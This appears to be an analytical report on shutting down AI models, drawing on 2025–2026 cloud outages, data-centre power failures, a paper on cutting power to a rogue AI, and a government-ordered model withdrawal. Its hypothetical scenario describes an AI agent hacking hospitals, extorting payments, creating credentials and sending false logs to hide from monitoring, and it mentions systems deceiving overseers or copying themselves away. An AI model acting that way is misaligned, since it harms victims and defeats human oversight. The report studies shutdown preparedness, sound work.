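Requests to Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services first pass through a shared group of servers called the network gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft began installing a Windows fix written only for these servers, and it ran for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, however, the fix made newer machines with many processor cores stop responding, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Tasks on different cores competed for the same lock, which lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data, and this used up the machines' processor capacity and memory. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage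 on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's load tests missed the fault because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together triggered the fault. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) had moved onto the same gateway, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the hidden fault.

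Automatic rerouting then made the problem much worse. Whenever a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic controls sent its share of requests to servers that still worked. If total traffic stays constant and a fraction *f* of equally powerful servers is out, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its usual load:

- with 14 per cent out, about the share already missing when the outage began, 1.16 times;
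- with 50 per cent out, twice;
- with 80 per cent out, five times.

Each failure therefore made the next more likely. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), Microsoft attributed the extra load during the response to this rerouting, since overall traffic had not grown. At worst, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Microsoft's barriers for keeping a failure within one region did not work, and the preliminary report did not explain why.

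| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that Exchange Online uses |
| 16:20 | Users begin to lose access |
| Within two hours | More than 80% of gateway servers stop responding |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start installing a corrected version |
| 14:17 | Webmail is back to normal worldwide |
| 16:10 | Microsoft dates the end of the active disruption |
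| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The last two times come from Microsoft's final report, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Some accounts, including *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), put the outage at more than 24 hours. Microsoft's own count is 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). Redmond was without email for nearly 18 hours.

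### Why a repair took fifteen hours to begin

Before the corrected version was ready, engineers rerouted traffic, blocked some of it and restarted servers. *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported during the outage that these steps had brought only partial improvement. Waiting requests overwhelmed each server as soon as it restarted, much as the backlog had overwhelmed Amazon's lease manager a year earlier. Microsoft conceded that its automated recovery was not built for such a broad failure.

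The age of the fault also hindered recovery. Cloud companies usually recover from a bad change by reinstalling the previous version or turning off a feature flag, a software switch that controls one piece of code. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of its Copilot assistant and agents, said that neither method could quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers wrote a new update that restored the Windows code's old behaviour, then restarted the servers in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

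An AI developer could run into the same difficulty. If a model starts misbehaving the day after release, the developer would naturally go back to the previous version. But if the problem appears only months later, the old version may no longer be ready to run at full scale. The developer then needs a way to turn the model off without replacing it.

Microsoft's public explanation also kept changing. Early on 13 November it reported good results from patching a routing and authentication component. Around noon Eastern time it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade that had caused trouble after a recent network change, according to *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026). In its preliminary report two days later, Microsoft pointed to the July fix and attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue. In its final report, it attributed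 the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Someone deciding that Friday whether to intervene would have relied on a diagnosis that Microsoft soon replaced.

Microsoft said during the outage that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused it. The first question for anyone considering a halt is whether either one is the cause, and it may be possible to answer that long before engineers understand the fault.

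### What the outage did to AI services and their neighbours

Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that the outage hit, but the effect on them was narrow. Both companies reported trouble with their Microsoft 365 connectors, which let ChatGPT and Claude read a user's Microsoft email and files. According to *微软突发，大面积宕机* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, OpenAI warned that new connections might fail and that the tools might not work, while Anthropic traced its problem to an outside supplier. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) described the failures as intermittent.

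An agent that answered customers' email through such a connector would have lost access to the mailbox, but it could still have browsed the web, written code or used another company's services. Blocking a connector can therefore stop one kind of action while the model keeps running. Microsoft could presumably refuse requests from a single connector without interrupting anyone's email. In the outage, the connectors stopped only because the service behind them had stopped for 450 million users, a figure from Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026).

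The disruption to everyone else was large. Courts in the United States postponed cases, and Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might take longer. Hospitals, schools and transport agencies also had trouble. Reports of problems came from 74 countries and territories within an hour. A regulator could not justify causing that much damage to disable two chatbots' access to email.

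The other affected services listed in Microsoft's final report include Intune, which administrators use to manage employees' computers and phones, and Defender, a security product. A company might use either to remove a misbehaving agent from its staff's laptops. In this outage, it could have lost email and some of its management tools at the same time.

Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and the Office apps could switch to a route that avoided the gateway, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the disruption. Exchange Online carried too much traffic to switch. Companies that ran the older Exchange Server software on their own machines had no outage. If an AI service has a second route like this, blocking its main gateway will interrupt it only until the traffic moves.

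Such outages may become more frequent. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed a series of failures that November on companies patching many more vulnerabilities than before. AI models have been finding thousands of software flaws, which leaves companies less time to prepare each fix. If Clayton is right, emergency tools that share infrastructure with ordinary services will also fail more often.

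### The morning ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together

On Thursday 3 September 2026, three rival AI services had outages at the same time. Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages at each service are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down together. The companies' incident records give a rough timeline, although it is less clear when Claude's outage began than when the other two did.

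| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | about 13:30 | about 17:07 | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| Claude | before 14:43 | by 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

Most of these times and explanations come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok's outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes and that OpenAI's trouble began after the other two. All three were therefore failing together for about 34 minutes, perhaps longer if OpenAI's second round of errors came early enough.

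Nobody has shown a common cause for the outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a dependency that outsiders could not see.

Circumstantial evidence links Claude's failure to the Memphis outage. SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok (formerly xAI), apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the outage but did not name them. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Claude failed during the outage, and some users also complained about Google's Gemini, though Google had not confirmed a widespread failure. OpenAI is not known to rent from SpaceX, and it blamed its own routing. Most plausibly, the Memphis outage contributed to Claude's trouble and ChatGPT failed separately, but Anthropic's explanation is too vague to confirm this.

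A rough calculation supports that guess. Suppose each service is down 1 per cent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. If their failures are independent, all three are down together for 0.01³ of the year, or about half a minute. If Grok and Claude always fail together and ChatGPT fails independently, all three are down together for 0.01² of the year, or about 53 minutes. An overlap of 34 minutes is much less surprising in the second case.

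The calculation overstates the contrast, because independent failures are more likely to coincide on a weekday morning in the United States, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. News coverage also leaves out the many mornings without an overlap.

The Memphis failure did not stop Grok everywhere. SpaceXAI's APIs for the eastern and western United States failed, but its European API kept working, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages*. Anthropic reported elevated error rates across several models, so some requests to Claude still succeeded. Deliberately shutting down Memphis would therefore not have completely halted either model, and it would also have disrupted companies that SpaceXAI did not name.

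### Three accidental disconnections

A network cut happens when either the routes that tell the rest of the internet how to reach a service disappear or the machines that receive its traffic fail. Cloudflare has had both kinds of failure. The company receives visitors' requests to a website, filters out attacks, and passes legitimate requests to the website's own servers.

On 18 November 2025 that filtering layer failed, and many people could not reach ChatGPT, Claude or the social network X. Cloudflare attributed the failure to a change in database permissions, which made a query return duplicate entries and doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sends out a new copy of this file every few minutes, so the oversized version soon reached machines around the world. Software on those machines had a fixed limit on the file's contents and crashed.

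Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the service kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. By 13:37 they had concluded that the file was the cause, and by 14:30 most traffic was flowing. Most customers who wanted to send their traffic around Cloudflare could not log in to its control panel, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare check for automated visitors that had also failed.

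The second Cloudflare failure, in February 2026, removed routes to some customers' internet addresses. Some customers own blocks of addresses and ask Cloudflare to announce them to other networks so that traffic can reach them. Haranas reports that a cleanup job meant to remove unused blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers reversed the change.

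Microsoft's Azure cloud had a similar accident in its West US region on 23 July 2026. Engineers wanted to isolate one network device for maintenance, and first checked that at least one of the two redundant paths to the facility would stay open. *Microsoft’s Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) explains that automated systems then added more devices to the group to be isolated and removed routes that the check had not covered. Traffic could no longer enter or leave the region.

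| | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Cloudflare, February 2026 | Azure West US, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Oversized file after a database change | Cleanup job read an empty value as "all" | Maintenance automation removed extra routes |
| Spread | Worldwide | About 1,100 customer address blocks | All traffic in or out of one region |
| Diagnosis | Just over 2 hours | Hard for customers to trace to Cloudflare | Within the first hour |
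| Reversal | About 3 hours for most traffic, under 6 for everything | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| What kept working | Websites' own servers | The other three quarters of the blocks | Services running entirely inside the region |

In the February case, customers and their suppliers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source, according to an analysis by the monitoring firm ThousandEyes, cited by Haranas. A deliberate network halt could cause the same confusion. If the authorities block a model's addresses without announcing it, the developer's engineers may mistake the block for a fault and spend a few hours working around it.

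Both route failures happened because software acted on a longer list of targets than anyone had intended. Messageware's *microsoft 365 down a maintenance bug not an attack*, a blog post by a software vendor, compares them with a failure of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in May 2026 and argues that a safety check should refer back to what the person originally asked for. This is sensible advice for halting an AI deployment too. Whoever carries out the halt should compare the final list of addresses with the written order just before acting, because the list may have grown since somebody approved it.

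### What a network cut leaves running

Disconnecting Azure West US did not switch off the computers there. If an agent, the model directing it and the database it was damaging had all been in the region that morning, the damage could have continued for five hours while the agent's owner, outside the region, had no way to reach it. If the agent had been targeting a hospital in another state, the disconnection would have protected the hospital immediately. Cutting the network is therefore a way to contain a model, but halting it also requires someone to stop the machines.

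Engineers need to stop the machines before restoring the region's connection, because otherwise the agent can resume what it was doing. To do that, they need another way into the region, such as a separate management network or staff in the building.

A front-end failure, like ChatGPT's sign-in trouble during the Amazon outage, can block users without stopping the model. When Cloudflare's filters crashed, the model behind ChatGPT's website could still continue work already in progress and handle requests that arrived by a route that avoided Cloudflare. Someone who checked only whether the website loaded would have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped.

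Outages also make monitoring less reliable. The July failure delayed Azure measurements in Datadog, which companies use to monitor their systems, and caused connection failures in MongoDB Cloud, a database service. At least 19 outside services had trouble, and 16 still listed active incidents after Microsoft declared recovery. An engineer using one of these tools to confirm that a model had stopped might have been looking at old data.

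These accidents are weak evidence about how precise a deliberate cut could be. They hit every service behind the failed layer, including rivals, because nobody had chosen a target. A network company can normally block one customer, and the February job was meant to remove individual address blocks. How precise a network block can be depends on whether the model has its own address. Customers who buy through a marketplace such as Amazon Bedrock reach several developers' models through the same regional address, so blocking it would also halt competitors' models. To block only one model, Amazon has to read each request and refuse those for that model, which it does in its own service and not at the network level.

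After the July failure, Microsoft advised organisations with critical data to consider using several regions. If an AI developer follows this advice, isolating its model from the network will require cutting off every region the developer uses.

### One faulty update, worldwide

An accident at Google on 12 June 2025 showed that cutting every region at once is technically possible. Google Cloud's Service Control system checks whether each incoming request has permission and is within the customer's limits. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added code to it that could not handle blank fields. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, somebody inserted a policy that contained them. According to Google's incident report, the data reached every region within seconds, and Service Control began crashing around the world.

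Customers' existing virtual servers kept running, as they did in the Amazon failure, but many requests to Google's cloud services returned errors. Cloudflare also lost several services because one of its storage systems depended partly on Google's cloud. A customer who used Cloudflare to avoid depending on Google would have had little reason to expect that.

Google's response provides one of the better measurements of how quickly a large company can disable something worldwide. The new code had come with a switch for disabling that part of the system, which Google calls a red button. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and finished applying it worldwide within 40. Amazon's worldwide halt of its DNS automation took about five hours, though restoring service came first. A developer could prepare a switch like Google's for each of its models.

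Recovery took longer in Google's largest regions. In Iowa, copies of Service Control overloaded their shared database as they restarted, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Microsoft had two comparable failures that October in Azure Front Door, the network through which many Azure customers and Microsoft's own services receive their traffic. On 9 October 2025, a cleanup of faulty customer records bypassed Microsoft's protection system and let bad data through to later stages. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that this failure disrupted 26 per cent of Front Door's data plane in Europe and Africa. On 29 October, an accidental configuration change caused the second failure. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025) logged it from 11:00 a.m. to 7:45 p.m. Eastern time. Microsoft restored the network gradually so that returning traffic would not overload it.

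The usual remedy is to release changes in stages. After the June failure, Google promised to spread global data gradually so it could catch errors along the way. But a staged release would slow a halt, and skipping the stages let Microsoft's bad data through on 9 October. Google's red button suggests a way around this. A developer can install the switch in every region at an ordinary pace and test it in each one, so that in an emergency it only has to send a short signal.

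## Loss of power at data centres in London and the Gulf

Blocking a network leaves the machines running, and a software switch works only if the software around it does. Cutting the electricity is more direct because a chip cannot compute without power. But powerful models run on many machines at once, and as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." Even one building is hard to cut off from power, because engineers design data centres to keep running when the grid fails.

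Data centres in three cloud regions lost power in 2026. Drone strikes and fire cut power to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf from March, and a cable fault and a misconfigured controller cut power to part of Google's London region in October. A Brown University paper published eight days after the London failure examines whether American officials could deliberately cut power to a data centre.

### How backup power takes over

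Google Cloud (2026) describes the power supply of its London site in a detailed incident report. Two separate feeds, A and B, bring in electricity from the utility, and either can supply the whole building. Staff can also switch to a reserve connection by hand. Behind these are diesel generators and a large set of batteries. When the mains fail, the backup should work like this:

1. The batteries supply the servers immediately. They last about five minutes.
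2. A controller, which is a small industrial computer, detects the drop in voltage and starts the generators.
3. The generators get into step with one another, so that their alternating currents rise and fall together.
4. The controller transfers the building to the generators before the batteries run out.

If every step works, the servers never lose power, and the generators can run as long as somebody delivers fuel. A utility that disconnects a data centre on purpose sets off the same sequence as a storm that cuts the grid supply.

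The sequence does not always work. In 2012 a voltage spike hit two Amazon data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS reported that one of them switched to its generators without trouble. At the other, the generators started but could not hold a steady voltage, so the batteries carried the servers until the mains returned. When the mains failed again half an hour later, the generators failed a second time.

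### Why London's generators never started

A routine generator test at the London site on 14 October 2026 found problems, and staff opened the circuit breaker on feed B to make repairs. Feed A then supplied the whole building. At 06:53 on 20 October an underground cable outside the site failed, cutting off feed A.

The batteries took over, but the controller never started the generators. Its sensors measured the voltage on the street side of the breakers, where feed B was still live, so it did not detect that the breakers were open and no power was getting through. The backup controller ran the same program and used the same sensors. Amazon's three Enactors had similarly shared a fault a year earlier.

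Staff tried to switch supplies remotely through the controller, which blocked them because of the same false reading. They then moved the building to the reserve connection, but the batteries ran out before they finished.

| London time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:53 | The cable fails and the batteries take over |
| 07:00 | The batteries run out; servers, storage and network equipment lose power |
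| 07:04 | Google's engineers receive automatic alerts |
| 07:09 | Work starts moving automatically to the other zones |
| 07:54 | The reserve connection begins supplying the site |
| 08:20 | Power is back in the data halls |
| 08:40 | Software starts placing jobs on the machines again |
| 11:45 | Engineers begin letting traffic return |
| 13:08 | 99.5% of virtual servers are healthy |

Google puts the disruption at 6 hours and 8 minutes, although the data halls were without power for only 80 minutes. The sudden loss of power had interrupted many storage devices mid-operation, and recovering them took most of the remaining time. Engineers held back other services during the recovery to avoid losing data.

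The building housed one of the region's three availability zones. The other two kept power but also had problems, because redirected work used up their spare capacity and some of the region's control software depended on components in the zone that lost power. One Google database service took up to 95 minutes to begin some of its automatic failovers. Haranas reports that the failure affected banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses, including Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank.

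### What the cut would have done to a model

A misbehaving model running in that building would have stopped at 07:00, seven minutes after the cable failed. If it also had copies in the other two zones, its users' requests would have started moving to them nine minutes later.

The copies in the dead zone could also have come back on their own. Google's software began rescheduling jobs 20 minutes after power returned to the data halls. In Dataflow, a Google service for processing large amounts of data, all the interrupted work eventually recovered without losing anything. Users could not cancel Dataflow jobs in the dead zone until the power came back. Someone who halts a model by cutting the power needs to make sure the cloud software will not restart it, and may be unable to cancel its jobs while the machines are off.

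Google has since corrected the controller and tested the generators under full load. It also told site staff to practise, twice per shift, a new emergency procedure that includes starting the generators and switching power supplies by hand before the batteries run out. This is a sensible precaution for the banks and hospitals that depend on the site, but anyone who cut the mains to stop a model would face staff who had rehearsed restoring power within five minutes.

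### Fire and drones in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. One entry in the AWS (2026) service log puts the strike at about 16:30 UAE time, though another puts the zone's loss of power at about 16:00. The fire department shut off the mains and the generators. Five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on.

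Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had struck near one in Bahrain, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Water used to fight the fires added to the damage.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One of three zones loses power | No failure reported |
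| 2 March | A second zone loses power | One zone loses power |
| April | AWS calls the region unable to support customers reliably | A second zone fails and the region becomes unavailable |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in the first zone | AWS gives up on data held only in the region |

With one zone off, the UAE region mostly kept working, and AWS's storage service S3 worked normally. After the second zone failed, S3 requests often failed, and customers could not launch servers anywhere in the region. The failure also disrupted the console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their machines. AWS said servers already running in the third zone should not be affected. A developer trying to halt a model there could have had the same trouble reaching the controls as in Virginia the previous October. AWS partly restored the console about 11 hours after reporting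 the problem.

Bedrock, AWS's model marketplace, is on the list of affected services in both regions. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but whether the attacks affected its operations was not disclosed. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's platforms and mobile app also went down. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s AWS Reports Outage After UAE Data Center Struck by ‘Objects’* (2026) reports that the bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption without directly linking it to AWS.

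Recovery has taken far longer than in London because the buildings were damaged. On 2 March AWS expected recovery to take at least a day. By the end of April it expected several months. In September it was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

### How customers left the region

AWS first told customers to use the other zones in the UAE. After the second zone failed, it urged them to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Customers did most of the moving themselves, and it was easiest for those who already kept copies elsewhere.

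The software company Kong rebuilt its Gulf service in another region by the evening of 2 March, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). The move depended on certain AWS services that began working again only during that day. The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its customers' databases in Bahrain were down and that nobody could change them, move them or restore them from backups. According to AWS, most customers in Bahrain had left before the second zone failed in April.

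A long power cut gives every customer, including the developer of the model that someone is trying to stop, a reason to move its workloads. If officials cut the power without telling the developer why, its engineers would probably treat the cut as an accident and restart the model in another country. The cloud company might advise them to do so.

### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. The paper covers only American authority and only the sites where models serve users. Serving a model takes much less computing power than training one, so these sites are more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than training sites.

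The paper lists the possible responses in order of escalation, which the CSET brief does not do with its intervention levels. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
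| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators | One missed route is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
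| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses machines abroad |

Officials would need the sixth rung only if the others had failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways this could happen: the developer will not act, it cannot act, an attacker or the AI system has compromised its controls, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. A capable system might cause any of these by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so the four could easily occur together. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore understate the risk.

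### The case in which officials might want a power cut

The paper by Colgan and colleagues concentrates on what it calls a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately capable system is running somewhere identifiable and no developer can shut it down. In a more extreme case, such as a threat to civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

In the example, a mid-sized company privately licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in rented space at a colocation data centre, where many tenants keep their machines. The licence restricts what the company may build but gives the original developer no control over the finished agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials through the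 company's billing account and sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to disconnect a data centre from the grid could fail. Officials may be unable to find the machines, or on-site backup power may keep them running. Officials would also face legal and institutional uncertainty, including over which emergency powers apply. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown if private companies do not act voluntarily, and call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise existing policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system, with too little on how to carry out the decision.

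The paper excludes agents that can quickly copy themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move to new machines faster than officials can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power will probably not stop it, even if every legal and technical problem is solved.

### Data centres that left the grid and kept running

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had two large such events.

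In July 2024 a piece of equipment failed on a transmission line, and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their generators at the same time. Power stations were still producing the electricity that the data centres had stopped taking, and the sudden surplus could have caused widespread blackouts. The grid operator PJM and the local utility had to work to prevent them (Quartz, 2026).

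The second case was twice as large. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) argues for new reliability rules, citing the loss of more than 3 gigawatts of demand. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that translated a TechCrunch report, data centres using about 3.1 gigawatts left the grid within roughly 30 seconds after a power line failed in July 2026. The surplus peaked at 3.49 gigawatts and took another 11 minutes to settle. Lights flickered across the region, but there was no blackout.

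Data centres ran on backup power for several days after a fire at a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, according to the state's environmental regulator, cited by Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

American officials already count on data centres being able to leave the grid and keep working. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reported that during a heatwave in July 2026, the department told East Coast data centres to use their generators and leave more grid power for air conditioning. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) described an October order that let a power distributor direct its largest customers to use backup power if necessary.

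Some sites also generate their own electricity. The Colossus site in Memphis, which hosts Grok, has gas turbines and batteries, according to Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). Disconnecting such a site from the grid might reduce its capacity without turning it off.

### Whether a grid cut really is a weak backstop

The recorded cases support the paper's conclusion. When a site loses only its outside supply, a model running there stops only if the backup fails too. If the backup works 98 per cent of the time, to take an illustrative figure, cutting the mains at one site has a 1 in 50 chance of stopping the model. If the model runs at three sites whose backups fail independently, cutting the mains at all three has a chance of 0.02³, or 8 in a million, of stopping it at every site.

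The same controller error might exist in several buildings, which could make success more likely. Google planned to check sites with similar layouts and controllers for the error. But officials could not rely on such a fault, because even Google did not know about the one in London until the cable failed.

Cutting grid power would also do damage beyond the data centre. If a utility disconnected several large sites without preparation, the sudden surplus of electricity could resemble the one in Virginia. The grid operator would need time to reduce generation, which would make the halt take longer. If the backup power also failed, other customers in the building would lose service along with the model, as Google's customers did in London.

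The UAE fire is the only case here in which an outside authority deliberately cut power to a whole data centre. The shutdown worked because the firefighters shut off the generators as well as the mains. Colgan and colleagues are sceptical about cutting a site off from the grid, but the firefighters went well beyond that, so the case doesn't contradict them. Conditions were also unusually favourable. It was obvious which building was in trouble, the firefighters were already there, and Amazon had no reason to resist. In the Brown scenario, officials would have to find the building first and might then have to persuade a judge.

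### When the operator cooperates

A cooperating operator can switch off everything, including the backup. Google did something similar in the Netherlands in July 2026. Google Cloud (2026) traces the incident to a 3-millisecond voltage drop, after which a protective breaker tripped and the cooling failed. As the building heated up, Google quickly powered down servers, storage and network switches to protect them, according to w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026). The interruption lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes.

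| | Utility cuts the mains | Authority enters the site | Operator shuts down the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the generators | They start automatically | The authority has to switch them off | Staff prevent them from starting |
| Closest recorded case | Virginia, 2024 and 2026, by accident | UAE fire, March 2026 | Netherlands, July 2026 |
| Main obstacle | Backup power | Finding the site and getting in | The operator has to agree |

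Staff who know the site can also shut the servers down properly first, which avoids much of the storage trouble that Google had in London, and then disable the generators' automatic start and disconnect the batteries. In a colocation building, the operator can usually cut the power to one tenant's racks and leave the others running.

An operator that is willing to do all this can normally stop the model's machines through software, without cutting power. Physical cuts are most useful when nobody can trust that software, for instance if the agent has taken control of it or is falsifying its reports. A technician can see that a rack has no power even if every screen shows false information. But the London controller was also software, and it rejected a legitimate command from the site's own staff, so a cut meant to work against a compromised system needs breakers that people can operate by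 hand.

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* defends controls on electricity as one imperfect safeguard among several. Tests may miss a dangerous ability and cloud companies may overlook a customer, but energy controls would fail for partly different reasons, so adding them could reduce the total risk. This is a good argument for preparing physical shutdowns with operators in advance. It is a weaker argument for cutting grid power alone, since backup power will usually keep a data centre running.

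The number of sites matters more here than the number of companies. If an agent runs only in one rented part of a colocation building, an operator can stop it within minutes by turning off the racks there. A model on a hyperscaler's cloud may have copies in several zones and regions, each with its own batteries and generators.

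## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic withdrew it from all customers worldwide to comply with a US export-control order. Nobody had to block a network or cut power to a building. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described this as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

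The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but offered Mythos 5 only to approved members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts.

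### From a warning to an order

Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, while testing Fable 5 and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

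| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy warns Bessent |
| 12 June, 13:00 | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 17:21 | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 20:50 | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 21:26 | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| About 22:00 | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
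| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 90-minute limit came by telephone, before the written order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the caller spoke of a "national security threat" and gave no details. The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still running. Nearly three hours later, Anthropic received the binding order in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complied that evening.

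Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the release a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks concerned only the jailbreak.

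The deciding stage therefore took about a day from Jassy's call, and the executing stage took at most 4 hours and 39 minutes from the letter's arrival. The second figure is not a good measure of technical speed, because Anthropic presumably also had to work out whom the letter covered and contact its resellers. Google took 40 minutes to apply its red button worldwide in June 2025.

### How each seller switched the model off

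Anthropic had launched Fable 5 through its own services and all three big cloud marketplaces, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Amazon sold it through two services, Amazon Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and Claude Platform on AWS across the Americas, Europe and Asia Pacific (Channy, 2026).

| Seller | How the model stopped | Time on record (Eastern) |
|---|---|---|
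| Anthropic's own services | Anthropic disabled it | Notice at 20:50 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions | Notice at 21:26 |
| Google Vertex AI | Google published no account | None |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic ran the model itself, so it could stop it directly | None |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub suspended it in all Copilot products | 12 June, no hour given |

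The two exact times come from copies of the companies' status notices in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). These are the times when each company announced the change, so access may have ended somewhat earlier or later.

Google's role is the least clear. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Fable 5's launch on 9 June but neither its suspension nor its return. Anthropic later promised to "re-enable access" on Google Cloud, so access had evidently stopped there too.

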